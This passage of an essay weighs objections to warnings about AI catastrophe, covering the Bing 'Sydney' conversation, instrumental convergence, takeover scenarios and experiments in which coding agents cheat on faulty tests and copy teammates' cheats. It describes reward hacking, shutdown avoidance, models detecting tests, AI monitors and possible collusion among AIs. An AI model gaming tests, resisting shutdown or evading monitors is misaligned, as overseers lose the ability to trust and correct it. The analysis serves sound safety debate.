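The content objection addresses the reasons behind the warnings. Its proponents argue that an LLM continues text in the way its training makes likely, so a chatbot that produces something alarming is working as its designers intended. They conclude that we can learn nothing from such output about machines having aims of their own or escaping control. Edesess's example is the best-known alarming conversation with a chatbot.

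On Valentine's Day 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, spent two hours chatting with a test version of Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on a model from OpenAI. He published an account with the transcript, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He told the chatbot about the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", where people hide their darkest traits, and asked it to describe its own and "be as unfiltered as possible". It produced a list of wishes, including to be free, powerful and alive. Roose replied that he felt good about it and liked how honest and vulnerable the chatbot was being with him.

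About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot wrote that its name was really Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. When Roose said he was happily married, it wrote that he wasn't. He asked for help buying a rake, and it gave him some advice and links, then returned to the subject of love. Roose later asked Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, why the chatbot had done this, and Scott said he didn't know.

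Edesess thinks he knows why Bing replied as it did. The training text included hundreds or perhaps thousands of romance novels, with passages very like the ones Bing produced. The model had learned to follow a question about dark desires with such a passage, so it "did precisely what it was designed to do". In his view, anyone who understands the training can see that the replies were predictable.

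The part about fiction is probably right, and Roose raised it himself in the original column. He wrote that he knew these models predict the next words in a sequence, and that this one might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea more fully in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. In their account, a chatbot plays a character that starts from its makers' instructions and changes as the conversation goes on. Love triangles and murderous computers are familiar stories, so a user can steer the chatbot into playing a rejected lover or a rogue AI, even unintentionally. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) finds this in the transcript, where Roose introduced a common film plot by typing that the chatbot's makers were probably afraid it would become too powerful and betray them.

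But it's easy to call the replies predictable afterwards. The internet also contains plenty of text in which a polite assistant declines a personal question, or a friend takes the hint and changes the subject. If Bing had done either, Edesess could have pointed to that text instead. His explanation fits anything the chatbot might have written, so no one could have used it to predict that this conversation would turn to love, or return to love after the exchange about the rake. Microsoft and OpenAI knew far more about the training than Edesess does, and they still released a chatbot that behaved this way to testers.

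In his argument, "designed" can also refer to either the training objective or the behavior developers want from the product. Developers choose an objective, such as predicting the next token, to get that behavior, but a model can do what it was trained to do and still behave in ways they didn't want. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft said that in long sessions Bing could give replies not "in line with our designed tone". It also said that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Soon afterwards Microsoft limited each session to five exchanges.

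The podcast host Andy Mills called the episode "misaligned", a label Edesess rejects. The word refers to this gap between what the makers wanted and what the system did. If Edesess's explanation is correct, it explains how the gap arose but doesn't show that there was none.

He has a stronger case when he says it's a leap from Bing to human extinction. Roose himself told readers not to head for the nearest bunker, because Bing could talk about hacking and propaganda but couldn't carry out either. A warning based only on that conversation would be weak.

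Since then, developers have connected models to tools, so what the models write can lead to actions. Shanahan and colleagues anticipated this in 2023. They insisted that a chatbot has no hidden self with its own agenda and that it is "role-play all the way down". But they added that once the role-play can affect the world, for instance through email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one begins to look "a little moot". TechCentral.ie dismissed the break-in at Hugging Face as a simulation of thought that copied hacker games, and LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Even if both are right, Hugging Face's systems were just as compromised.

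The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, blames the people who failed to engineer safe conditions for the test, and objects to stories about scheming agents that escape their cages. She may well be right about who is to blame, but a warning is about what will happen, and people could fail in the same way again with a more capable system.

### Whether predicting text limits what a system can do

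A stronger version of the objection is that a system that only predicts text can't become capable enough to be dangerous, whatever it is connected to. In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, Brooks said LLMs "just know what words sort of work together". Davies goes further, writing that AI counts how often items have appeared near each other and reproduces the most frequent combinations, and that there is no evidence that innovation could come from this.

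Some simple probability shows how little follows from the fact that a system predicts the next word. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the words of a text. For any source of text whatever, the probability of the whole text is

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The chance that somebody writes "good morning", for instance, is the chance that they start with "good" times the chance that they follow "good" with "morning". The equation is true of romance novelists and of Einstein. If a machine had the right next-word probabilities for everything Einstein might have written, it would write as he did, physics included. So to say that a system predicts the next word describes the form of its output. How good the output can be depends on how good the probabilities are, and the equation puts no ceiling on that.

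A real network might never get near the right probabilities, and it wouldn't if it only counted combinations, as Davies says. There are about 8,000 trillion pairs of eight-digit numbers to add, far more than the tokens in any training collection, so a network that relied on counting would fail on nearly all of them. Networks that have learned to add use a method instead, like the rotations that researchers found inside LLMs. Davies could reply that a method for adding is also a kind of correlation. But if "correlation" covers anything a network might learn, including arithmetic, then the claim that AI only finds correlations no longer rules anything out.

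We can check how far this goes in practice, and in the autumn of 2026 mathematics provided a very hard test. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the pattern of the prime numbers in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day, and that people using AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

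Many of the ideas in an earlier AI proof of a related result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, were familiar. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that people had toyed with them but perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put them together. Much human innovation could be described the same way. Nobody could have found either proof by reproducing the most frequent combinations of words, because no proof existed yet.

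Two months before the Riemann proof, TechCentral.ie told its readers that an LLM "cannot reason". By October, LeCun was being more careful. At an event in Seoul, he said that today's AI merely reproduces what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These are large exceptions, because breaking into computers and much of AI research are software work.

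The remaining objection is a doubt about how widely such abilities extend. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry over to much beyond mathematics and coding. A model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would matter a lot, since taking over the world presumably has more in common with planning a wedding than with proving theorems. But people have to test this task by task, because the fact that models predict text doesn't settle which tasks they can do.

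A more technical version of the objection concerns motives. In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown relays an argument from a practitioner who writes as "Sam at apperceptive". Before the transformer, the most impressive systems learned by reinforcement. A program tried millions of moves, tracked which ones brought it closer to a goal, and built up a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Sam thinks a policy can reasonably be described as what the system wants. In his view, the people who run AI companies formed their fears around these systems, which worked only in small worlds like video games, and wrongly applied those fears to LLMs.

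Unlike the remark about predicting text, this argument is about something that a dangerous system would need and that LLMs are supposed to lack. It is less convincing because developers kept using reinforcement learning after they adopted the transformer, and still use it in post-training. Whether this gives a model anything like wants is a harder question, and the details of training do matter to the answer.

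### Reassurance is a prediction too

Tye Brady, the chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, also answered Musk at the 2017 event where Brooks spoke. "We will always be in charge of our technology," he said, according to Axios. That is a prediction about every machine anyone will ever build. If Hawking needed to know how a system works before saying that people might lose control of it, the same requirement applies to Brady's claim that they never will.

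The symmetry reply is that we should demand as much knowledge of people who predict safety as of people who predict disaster. It applies to Edesess when he says that the replies of LLMs are not inherently dangerous, and to LeCun, who told an audience in Seoul that an AI with superpowers couldn't suddenly appear and rule over humanity, because AI advances gradually and in many fields. Since 2023 LeCun has also said that engineers can make advanced AI safe by hard-wiring its objectives so that it can't produce output that breaks the rules. He may be right, but he is making a forecast about a machine that doesn't exist, and he says that nobody has a good design for one. His technical knowledge makes him worth listening to, as Hinton's does, but the record of his earlier forecasts is probably a better guide to how much weight to give this one.

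The symmetry doesn't extend to people who only decline to believe a warning. Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Yet he and his colleagues also wrote that the threat of extinction "cannot be ruled out". He can hold both views without knowing anything about the inside of an LLM, since pointing out a gap in an argument takes less knowledge than filling it. Most of Davies's essay also only questions the warnings, but he goes further when he asserts that we do know what AI is doing, and that claim needs supporting argument as anyone else's would.

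Stronger claims also need more evidence, whichever side makes them. Someone who says the risk deserves attention needs much less evidence than Yudkowsky, who says everyone will die if somebody builds superhuman AI under present conditions. Likewise, someone who says the risk is small needs less evidence than LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction "at all".

Then there is the question of what the person giving the warning wants done. In a simple cost-benefit calculation, a precaution is worth its cost C if

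p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that risk that the precaution removes, and L is the loss. Take some made-up numbers. Suppose the loss would be 1,000 times the cost of having outsiders test new models, and the testing would remove a tenth of the risk. Then it pays for itself if p is above 1 percent. Suppose a worldwide ban costs 200 times as much as the testing and removes all of the risk. It pays for itself only above 20 percent. Somebody who puts the risk at 10 percent should support the testing and oppose the ban, and somebody who opposes even the testing has to be confident that the risk is under 1 percent, or that the testing wouldn't work. (The formula is less helpful for extinction than it looks. If we make L large enough, it will recommend almost any precaution on almost any probability.)

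Readers of Davies's essay argued over this in the comments. One thought Davies now had to show that there was nothing to worry about, since Nobel and Turing Award winners found it plausible that somebody would build such machines. Another answered that Yudkowsky and Soares were asking for a worldwide moratorium, which made sense only if the probability was high and the date was near, so Davies could fairly ask for evidence of both. The same commenter doubted that precautions could work at all before anyone knows what technology AGI will use, which would mean that r in the formula might be close to zero. This is a serious point, and it supports a version of the knowledge requirement, because someone who proposes a particular safeguard does need to know something about the system it is meant for.

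In aviation, the manufacturer has to show that a new airliner is safe. Passengers don't have to prove that it will crash, and they don't need to know thermodynamics to ask whether anyone has tested it. LeCun told TIME that it would be stupid to put a thousand people on an untested jet and hope for the best. If AI is like a jet, the companies that build it should have to show that it is safe. A critic can answer that we ask this of airliners because we know they can crash, and that nobody makes toaster manufacturers prove that their toasters won't wipe out humanity. So the people who warn have to give some reason to think AI could cause a catastrophe before they can ask the companies to prove that it is safe.

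## The argument that a warning can stand without that knowledge

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can give people a reason to fear AI without describing the inside of any model. Their book does explain how developers train an LLM, and Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, calls that chapter "a marvel of technical journalism". But their case for catastrophe relies mainly on one fact from the chapter, that nobody needs to understand the weights that training produces.

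The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* says that some knowledge of how LLMs work helps people guess where the technology is going. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that LLMs have about 1 percent as many parameters as a human brain has synapses (the connections between nerve cells), which makes it easier to see why AI won't stay at its current level. A handful of people at Google invented the transformer, a fairly simple design that greatly improved on the recurrent neural networks previously used to process text, so another small team might one day make a similar advance.

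Attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, so a text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000, so ten times the text needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, unless engineers find a more efficient method.

Knowing other facts helps people recognize bad arguments. Some people say that AI can't be dangerous because it is "just math". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, by the same standard, human thinking is a lot of biochemistry. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, started calling itself MechaHitler. Someone who believes that programmers write a chatbot's replies would conclude that somebody at the company had told it to, while someone who knows about training can see that the developers might have caused this by accident while pushing the model in another direction.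 Yudkowsky and Soares consider both possibilities bad, in different ways.

All of this is fairly basic knowledge of how the models are designed. Yudkowsky looked up finer details, such as the formula for a SwiGLU neuron, but didn't memorise them because they didn't seem to matter for anything larger.

Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to the claim that only researchers at the cutting edge could know whether AI is likely to destroy humanity. They accept that some questions in other sciences do require such expertise, but say that experts there can usually point to a specific formula or experimental result that lay people don't understand. They "cannot offhand recall" a case in which experts called their knowledge entirely inaccessible to technically literate outsiders and turned out to be right.

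Some expert knowledge is hard to write down. A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. Brooks's sense of how long it takes to turn a robot into a product is probably of this kind, yet he conveyed it through examples of a taxi in Tokyo and some frustrated fire crews. So it is fair to ask an expert who says "trust me" for reasons. Newport has already given his by saying what he thinks LLMs can't do. People who give warnings need to give reasons too, and Hubinger's job at Anthropic doesn't exempt him from explaining his 10 percent.

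### Ice cubes and chess ratings

The book divides predictions into hard calls and easy calls. In a passage that Quirk quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine dropping an ice cube into a glass of hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody could work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later.

We can even predict the final temperature. Suppose the ice cube weighs 20 grams and is just at its melting point, and the glass holds 200 grams of water at 80 °C. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules, so melting the whole cube takes 6,680. The water loses about 836 joules for each degree it cools, so melting the cube cools it by about 8 degrees. After the meltwater mixes in, the water is at about 65 °C, if we ignore the heat that escapes. We can calculate this without knowing the position of any of the roughly 7 trillion trillion molecules in the glass.

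Their chess example is on another page of the companion site, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* A person who plays against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Chess players have a formula for this. Each player has an Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player can expect a score of

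E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. With equal ratings, E is 0.5. A 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Somebody who had never learned how a knight moves could use the formula to bet sensibly on a match.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of an AI that acts in the real world. As it gets smarter, its individual actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward.

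The comparison is weak because both predictions rest on many observed cases. Scientists learned that a gram of ice takes 334 joules to melt by melting ice and measuring the heat. An Elo rating summarizes games a player has already played, so a newcomer doesn't have one. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity, so there is no rating to put into the formula. Even in chess, the formula may be unreliable when the gap between ratings is much larger than in the games it was fitted to. For an amateur rated 1,100 against a version of Stockfish rated about 3,550, it gives an expected score of about one in 1.3 million. The amateur's best chance would probably be a bug in the program, and nobody has played enough such games to check the figure.

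The formula also assumes that both players start with the same pieces. A beginner could beat Stockfish if Stockfish had only a king and three pawns. In a conflict with an AI, humanity would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, makes the related point that intelligence is not the same as power. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army, but that army already has its guns, and the AI would have to build or seize weapons.

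Lastly, we know Stockfish's goal. The chess example supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, but gives no evidence about whether it would want something fatal to us. Quirk makes the same distinction, agreeing that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but doubting that it would certainly decide to.

The book also uses a lottery example for cases where we don't know the details of what someone will choose. If you buy a ticket tomorrow, Yudkowsky and Soares can't say how you will pick your numbers, but they can say that you won't win. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, only one of the 13,983,816 possible tickets wins the jackpot. They think that, similarly, very few of the goals a superintelligence could have would leave people alive and free. But the lottery prediction is strong because the machine draws the balls at random, whereas developers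 choose what to reward. The dispute over how much control that gives developers is about evolution and training, and the technical details matter to it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a more general point about the lack of past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Statisticians call such a group of past cases a reference class, and there is none for extinction by AI.

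Forecasters disagree widely about the risk from AI. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that in 2023 nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 percent probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. Another study asked 89 "superforecasters", who have better than average records of prediction, and other experts. They put the probability of extinction by AI before the end of this century at 0.38 percent. The two figures are for different events and dates, but that can hardly explain an 80-fold gap. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes that forecasts vary so much "because we are clueless", though she suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth.

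A lack of past cases doesn't always rule out a confident prediction. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an undiscovered planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Nobody had found a planet by calculation before, but Le Verrier had Newton's mechanics, which was well tested. Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument about goals and the means to achieve them, but no theory of intelligence as good as Newton's mechanics.

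### Instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that drivers have many different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel. Similarly, an AI's final goals may be impossible to guess, but some means are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom set out this idea, called instrumental convergence, in a 2012 paper. The EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* gives the usual examples, which are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can't do so after people switch it off, and it could calculate more with more computers.

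Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes the reverse inference, from a machine's design to its builder. If we found a huge machine strung with superconducting cables, we could tell that advanced aliens had built it without knowing what it was for, because builders with many different purposes would use such cables.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) expressed the idea mathematically. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proves that in many simplified decision problems, for most goals, the best course of action leads towards more power. As a simple illustration, suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves it a choice of 99 others. If its goal ranks the 100 outcomes in a random order, being switched off comes first only one time in 100, so the agent does better by staying on the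 other 99 times.

The agent in this example does not want to dominate anybody. LeCun's remark about orangutans therefore does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not rely on an AI having the instincts of a social animal. The argument also does not rely on any facts about transformers, tokens or gradient descent, so it would apply equally to a machine that worked on some principle nobody has thought of yet.

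But the example chooses the agent's ranking of outcomes at random. Developers could reward an AI for stopping when people tell it to, and if the training worked, being switched off would rank higher. The theorem is about perfectly optimal behaviour, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* leaves it to later work to extend the result to systems that learn. It also makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

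Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis but warns that it may not predict much. Often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know something about its goals. For example, whether an AI would be more powerful with a billion dollars or with the trust of a billion people depends on what it wants to do. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because control of everything is useful whatever the agent wants. That helps the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares, who write about such an agent, but it doesn't help predict what today's models will do.

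*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis and that none of the leading defences, including the theorems, establishes one. Even if resources are useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that an AI would go after enough of them to leave humanity with none, just as money is useful for most human goals but most people don't steal to get it.

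To get from instrumental convergence to a warning of catastrophe, somebody has to add at least these premises:

1. People will build AI that can plan and act far better than they can.
2. It will pursue goals over long periods, and won't simply do a task and stop.
3. Those goals will leave out human survival and freedom, or give them too little weight.
4. Taking control will serve those goals better than cooperating with people or obeying them.
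5. The attempt will succeed, although people will try to prevent it.

If somebody thinks each premise is 95 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. At 80 percent each it is 33 percent, and at 50 percent each it is 3 percent. So two people can accept the same argument, differ modestly about every step, and end up a long way apart. (Multiplying like this can also mislead, since a catastrophe might come about in some way that skips one of the steps.)

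None of the five premises refers to a particular architecture, but judging them takes different kinds of knowledge. The second and third depend on what training does to a model. The fifth depends on things like laboratory security. Kraus has doubts about this premise and suggests that fast, cheap language models could read everything a more capable AI writes and look for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AIs might side with one another.

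Kraus also thinks the book gives too little thought to what people will do before anyone builds a superintelligence. Its main scenario features an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time its training ends. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and when it attacks other computers, intelligence agencies blame human hackers. In December 2025 Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic. Within a year Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. By then, unlike in the story, companies were testing their models, investigators had traced the break-in at Hugging Face to AI agents, and more than 1,200 AI workers had asked the government for help in preparing to slow down. Kraus was right that people would notice, but they may still not do enough.

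### Ignorance as a reason for caution

Amodei wrote in 2025 that developers' lack of understanding of their own creations is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", as AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) reports. Some people argue that this is reason enough to be careful, because AI systems are becoming very powerful and nobody understands them well enough to be sure how they will behave.

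The argument depends on how powerful the systems are. Nobody can fully interpret the neural network in a spam filter either, but few people worry about it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues published that report five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is probably best read as a description of early 2026.

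Lovre's *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* makes an even more modest case. AI is likely to change every aspect of life faster than anything before it. Rapid change is hard to steer, especially when powerful countries, companies and people want different things, so the change might turn out very badly for humanity. Lovre says this implies nothing about how likely extinction is, and considers talk of exact probabilities a distraction. The conclusion is easy to accept because it claims so little, but the premise about the speed of change is a bold forecast.

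Ignorance alone doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. Someone who doesn't know what a superintelligence would want can't know that it would want something deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares reach near certainty only by adding that most of the goals it might have are deadly, which is the lottery comparison again. Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature, but adds that because "uncertainty cuts both ways", it is also too early for sceptics to declare victory.

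Ignorance does make it harder to be confident that the risk is tiny, and this matters to the cost-benefit calculation. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the risk is only 0.1 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the experts who worry are right and it is 20 percent. The probability to use is the weighted average:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

With the made-up costs from the earlier example, outside testing was worth paying for if the risk was above 1 percent, and a worldwide ban if it was above 20 percent. This person should therefore support the testing and oppose the ban, even though they are nearly sure that the risk is negligible. They would have to be about 95 percent sure to oppose the testing too.

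Not knowing how the models work is also a reason to make developers show that their systems are safe, as aircraft makers must. Developers should have to do this because they have the weights, the training data and the money. They don't need to understand everything about the systems first. A drug company has to show in trials that its drug is safe enough to sell, but it doesn't have to explain exactly how the drug works.

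Drug trials have two advantages that tests of AI may lack. A pill doesn't behave better because it is in a trial, whereas Anthropic has evidence that some of its models detect when they are being tested. And a bad drug harms only the people in the trial, rather than everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between the time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and the time when it is strong enough. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. Kraus replies that they don't make clear why the change would be so abrupt. If AI improves in small steps, each generation can help make the next one safer.

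### Vermeer's "prophecies"

RAND's Michael Vermeer objects to the forecasts themselves. In a remark quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he said that people usually present predictions of extinction as quantitative forecasts by qualified experts, but that they are "better understood as prophecies" because they rest on untestable assumptions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a similar complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

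In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

An AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads probably still couldn't kill everybody. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that was even deadlier. The AI would then have to deal with the communities that had isolated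 themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everybody either, but a few hundred million tons of certain much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win people's help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

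People who give warnings can reply that this falls far short of dismissing them. Vermeer's own study found two routes to extinction that might work. He also studied only extinction, while many warnings are about losing control. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI which had taken control would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to cause extinction. The obstacles Vermeer describes matter less if nobody is able to resist.

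Yudkowsky and Soares could add that he has confused a hard call with an easy one. They say they don't know which weapon an AI would use, which is the hard call. They claim only to know who would win, as with Stockfish. But this reply strengthens Khlaaf's complaint. If the failure of any particular scenario never counts against the warning, it is difficult to see what would. The best answer to her would be to say in advance which findings would lower the estimate. For example, someone who expects AI to seek power could agree to worry less if models became steadily more obedient as they became more capable, including when they had no sign that anyone was watching.

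Vermeer supports research on AI safety but rejects a shutdown, which he says makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI. However, someone could care a great deal about new medicines and still think they don't justify a 20 percent risk of extinction.

### Evidence from behaviour alone

Researchers can't test a forecast of extinction by waiting for it to come true, but they can test some of the assumptions behind it. One is the hope that AI agents would keep one another in check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether agents learn to cheat from their teammates.

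Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told the agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

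Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file, which showed each teammate's program from the round before and whether the system had accepted it. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33 percent of the agents cheated. A further experiment traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told the agents that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated when theirs did not.

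The file had a much larger effect once it contained something. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly helped. An AI reviewer that checked the programs let through one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the file still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. After three more rounds, 30 percent of the agents were cheating if the honest ones kept quiet, compared with 12 percent if they posted warnings.

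This is relevant to Kraus's suggestion that AI models could monitor other AI models. The reviewer was very good at spotting cheats, which is encouraging. But the agents that saw the cheats often copied them, so a monitoring system would also have to hide the cheats it finds from the other agents.

Vaid reached nearly all of these results by changing what the agents could see and counting how many cheated. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of gpt-5.6-luna, so Vaid couldn't look inside it. In one side experiment, Vaid read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to see whether an accepted cheat registered as permission to cheat. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, agents who saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those who saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak support, and the experiments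 that changed only the label are better evidence.

Cheating on a programming test is very different from taking over the world. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The spread was also temporary, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on a second problem.

Not every model behaved this way. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested, and two open models, were more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, but checking would require knowing how the two companies trained their models.

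## Where the details of training change the case for catastrophe

The case for catastrophe has five steps. People build very capable AI, the AI pursues goals, training gives it goals its makers did not intend, attempts to correct it fail, and it can defeat the people who oppose it. Knowing how developers train LLMs helps a great deal in assessing some of these steps and hardly at all in assessing others.

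Whether people will build very capable AI depends partly on how training works. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, the risk analyst Seth Baum (2024) reviewed what developers need more of to improve models, including text. He cited a projection that high-quality text would run out by 2026. It is now 2026 and models have kept improving, partly because reinforcement learning doesn't depend on finding more of that text. Knowledge of training therefore helps in judging whether very capable AI will be built, but people who have it can still be wrong. Baum also asked whether investors would keep paying for ever larger models, which is a financial question.

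The details of training matter more to whether an AI will pursue goals. Baum illustrated one kind of takeover by imagining an LLM that turns the whole world into a factory for choosing the best next token. Quintin Pope, a researcher who works on how minds come to have values, had argued against this kind of inference in 2023. Pope said that a model doesn't necessarily want to predict text just because it does so. Water lowers its gravitational energy by running downhill, but it doesn't dig out lake beds to get lower still. Pope added that if a prompt tells a model it can influence which texts go into its future training, the model doesn't simply choose the ones that are easiest to predict.

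This is a good argument against an AI obsessed with tokens, but a weaker one against an AI trained through reinforcement learning to complete long tasks, because such an AI has to find ways around obstacles to finishing them.

Whether correction will fail depends on how suddenly AI could become too strong to correct and on whether companies act on the problems they find. The last step, defeating human opposition, has the least to do with training, since a pathogen, for example, would be just as deadly whether or not a transformer had designed it.

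The remaining step concerns unintended goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a good outcome to a winning lottery ticket because they think training gives developers very little control over the goals an AI ends up with. To judge whether they are right, a reader has to know something about training.

### Why people like ice cream

Yudkowsky's main argument for this step is an analogy with evolution. For millions of years, natural selection favoured whichever genes left the most copies of themselves. People don't want as many descendants as possible, as they would if selecting for one thing reliably produced creatures that wanted it. They want things that used to lead to descendants. Our ancestors did better if they craved sugar and fat, which were scarce, and enjoyed sex, which produced children. Now that we can make ice cream and contraceptives, we satisfy the same desires in ways that do nothing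 for our genes.

Gradient descent also selects only for a good score. Yudkowsky expects the resulting AI to want various things that went along with good scores during training. The difference might not show until the AI had new options, just as the difference between what humans want and what evolution selected for didn't show until we had freezers. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

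Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, wrote a long reply in 2023 to a podcast in which Yudkowsky had made this case. Pope's main objection was that evolution and gradient descent adjust different things. Evolution can change only the genome, which sets up how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person then learns what to want over a lifetime, and evolution can't directly correct what they learn. Gradient descent directly changes the weights, which store a model's skills and preferences.

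The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or about 6.2 billion bits, and a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if the genome did nothing except describe the brain, it would have only about one bit for every 16,000 connections, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight separately.

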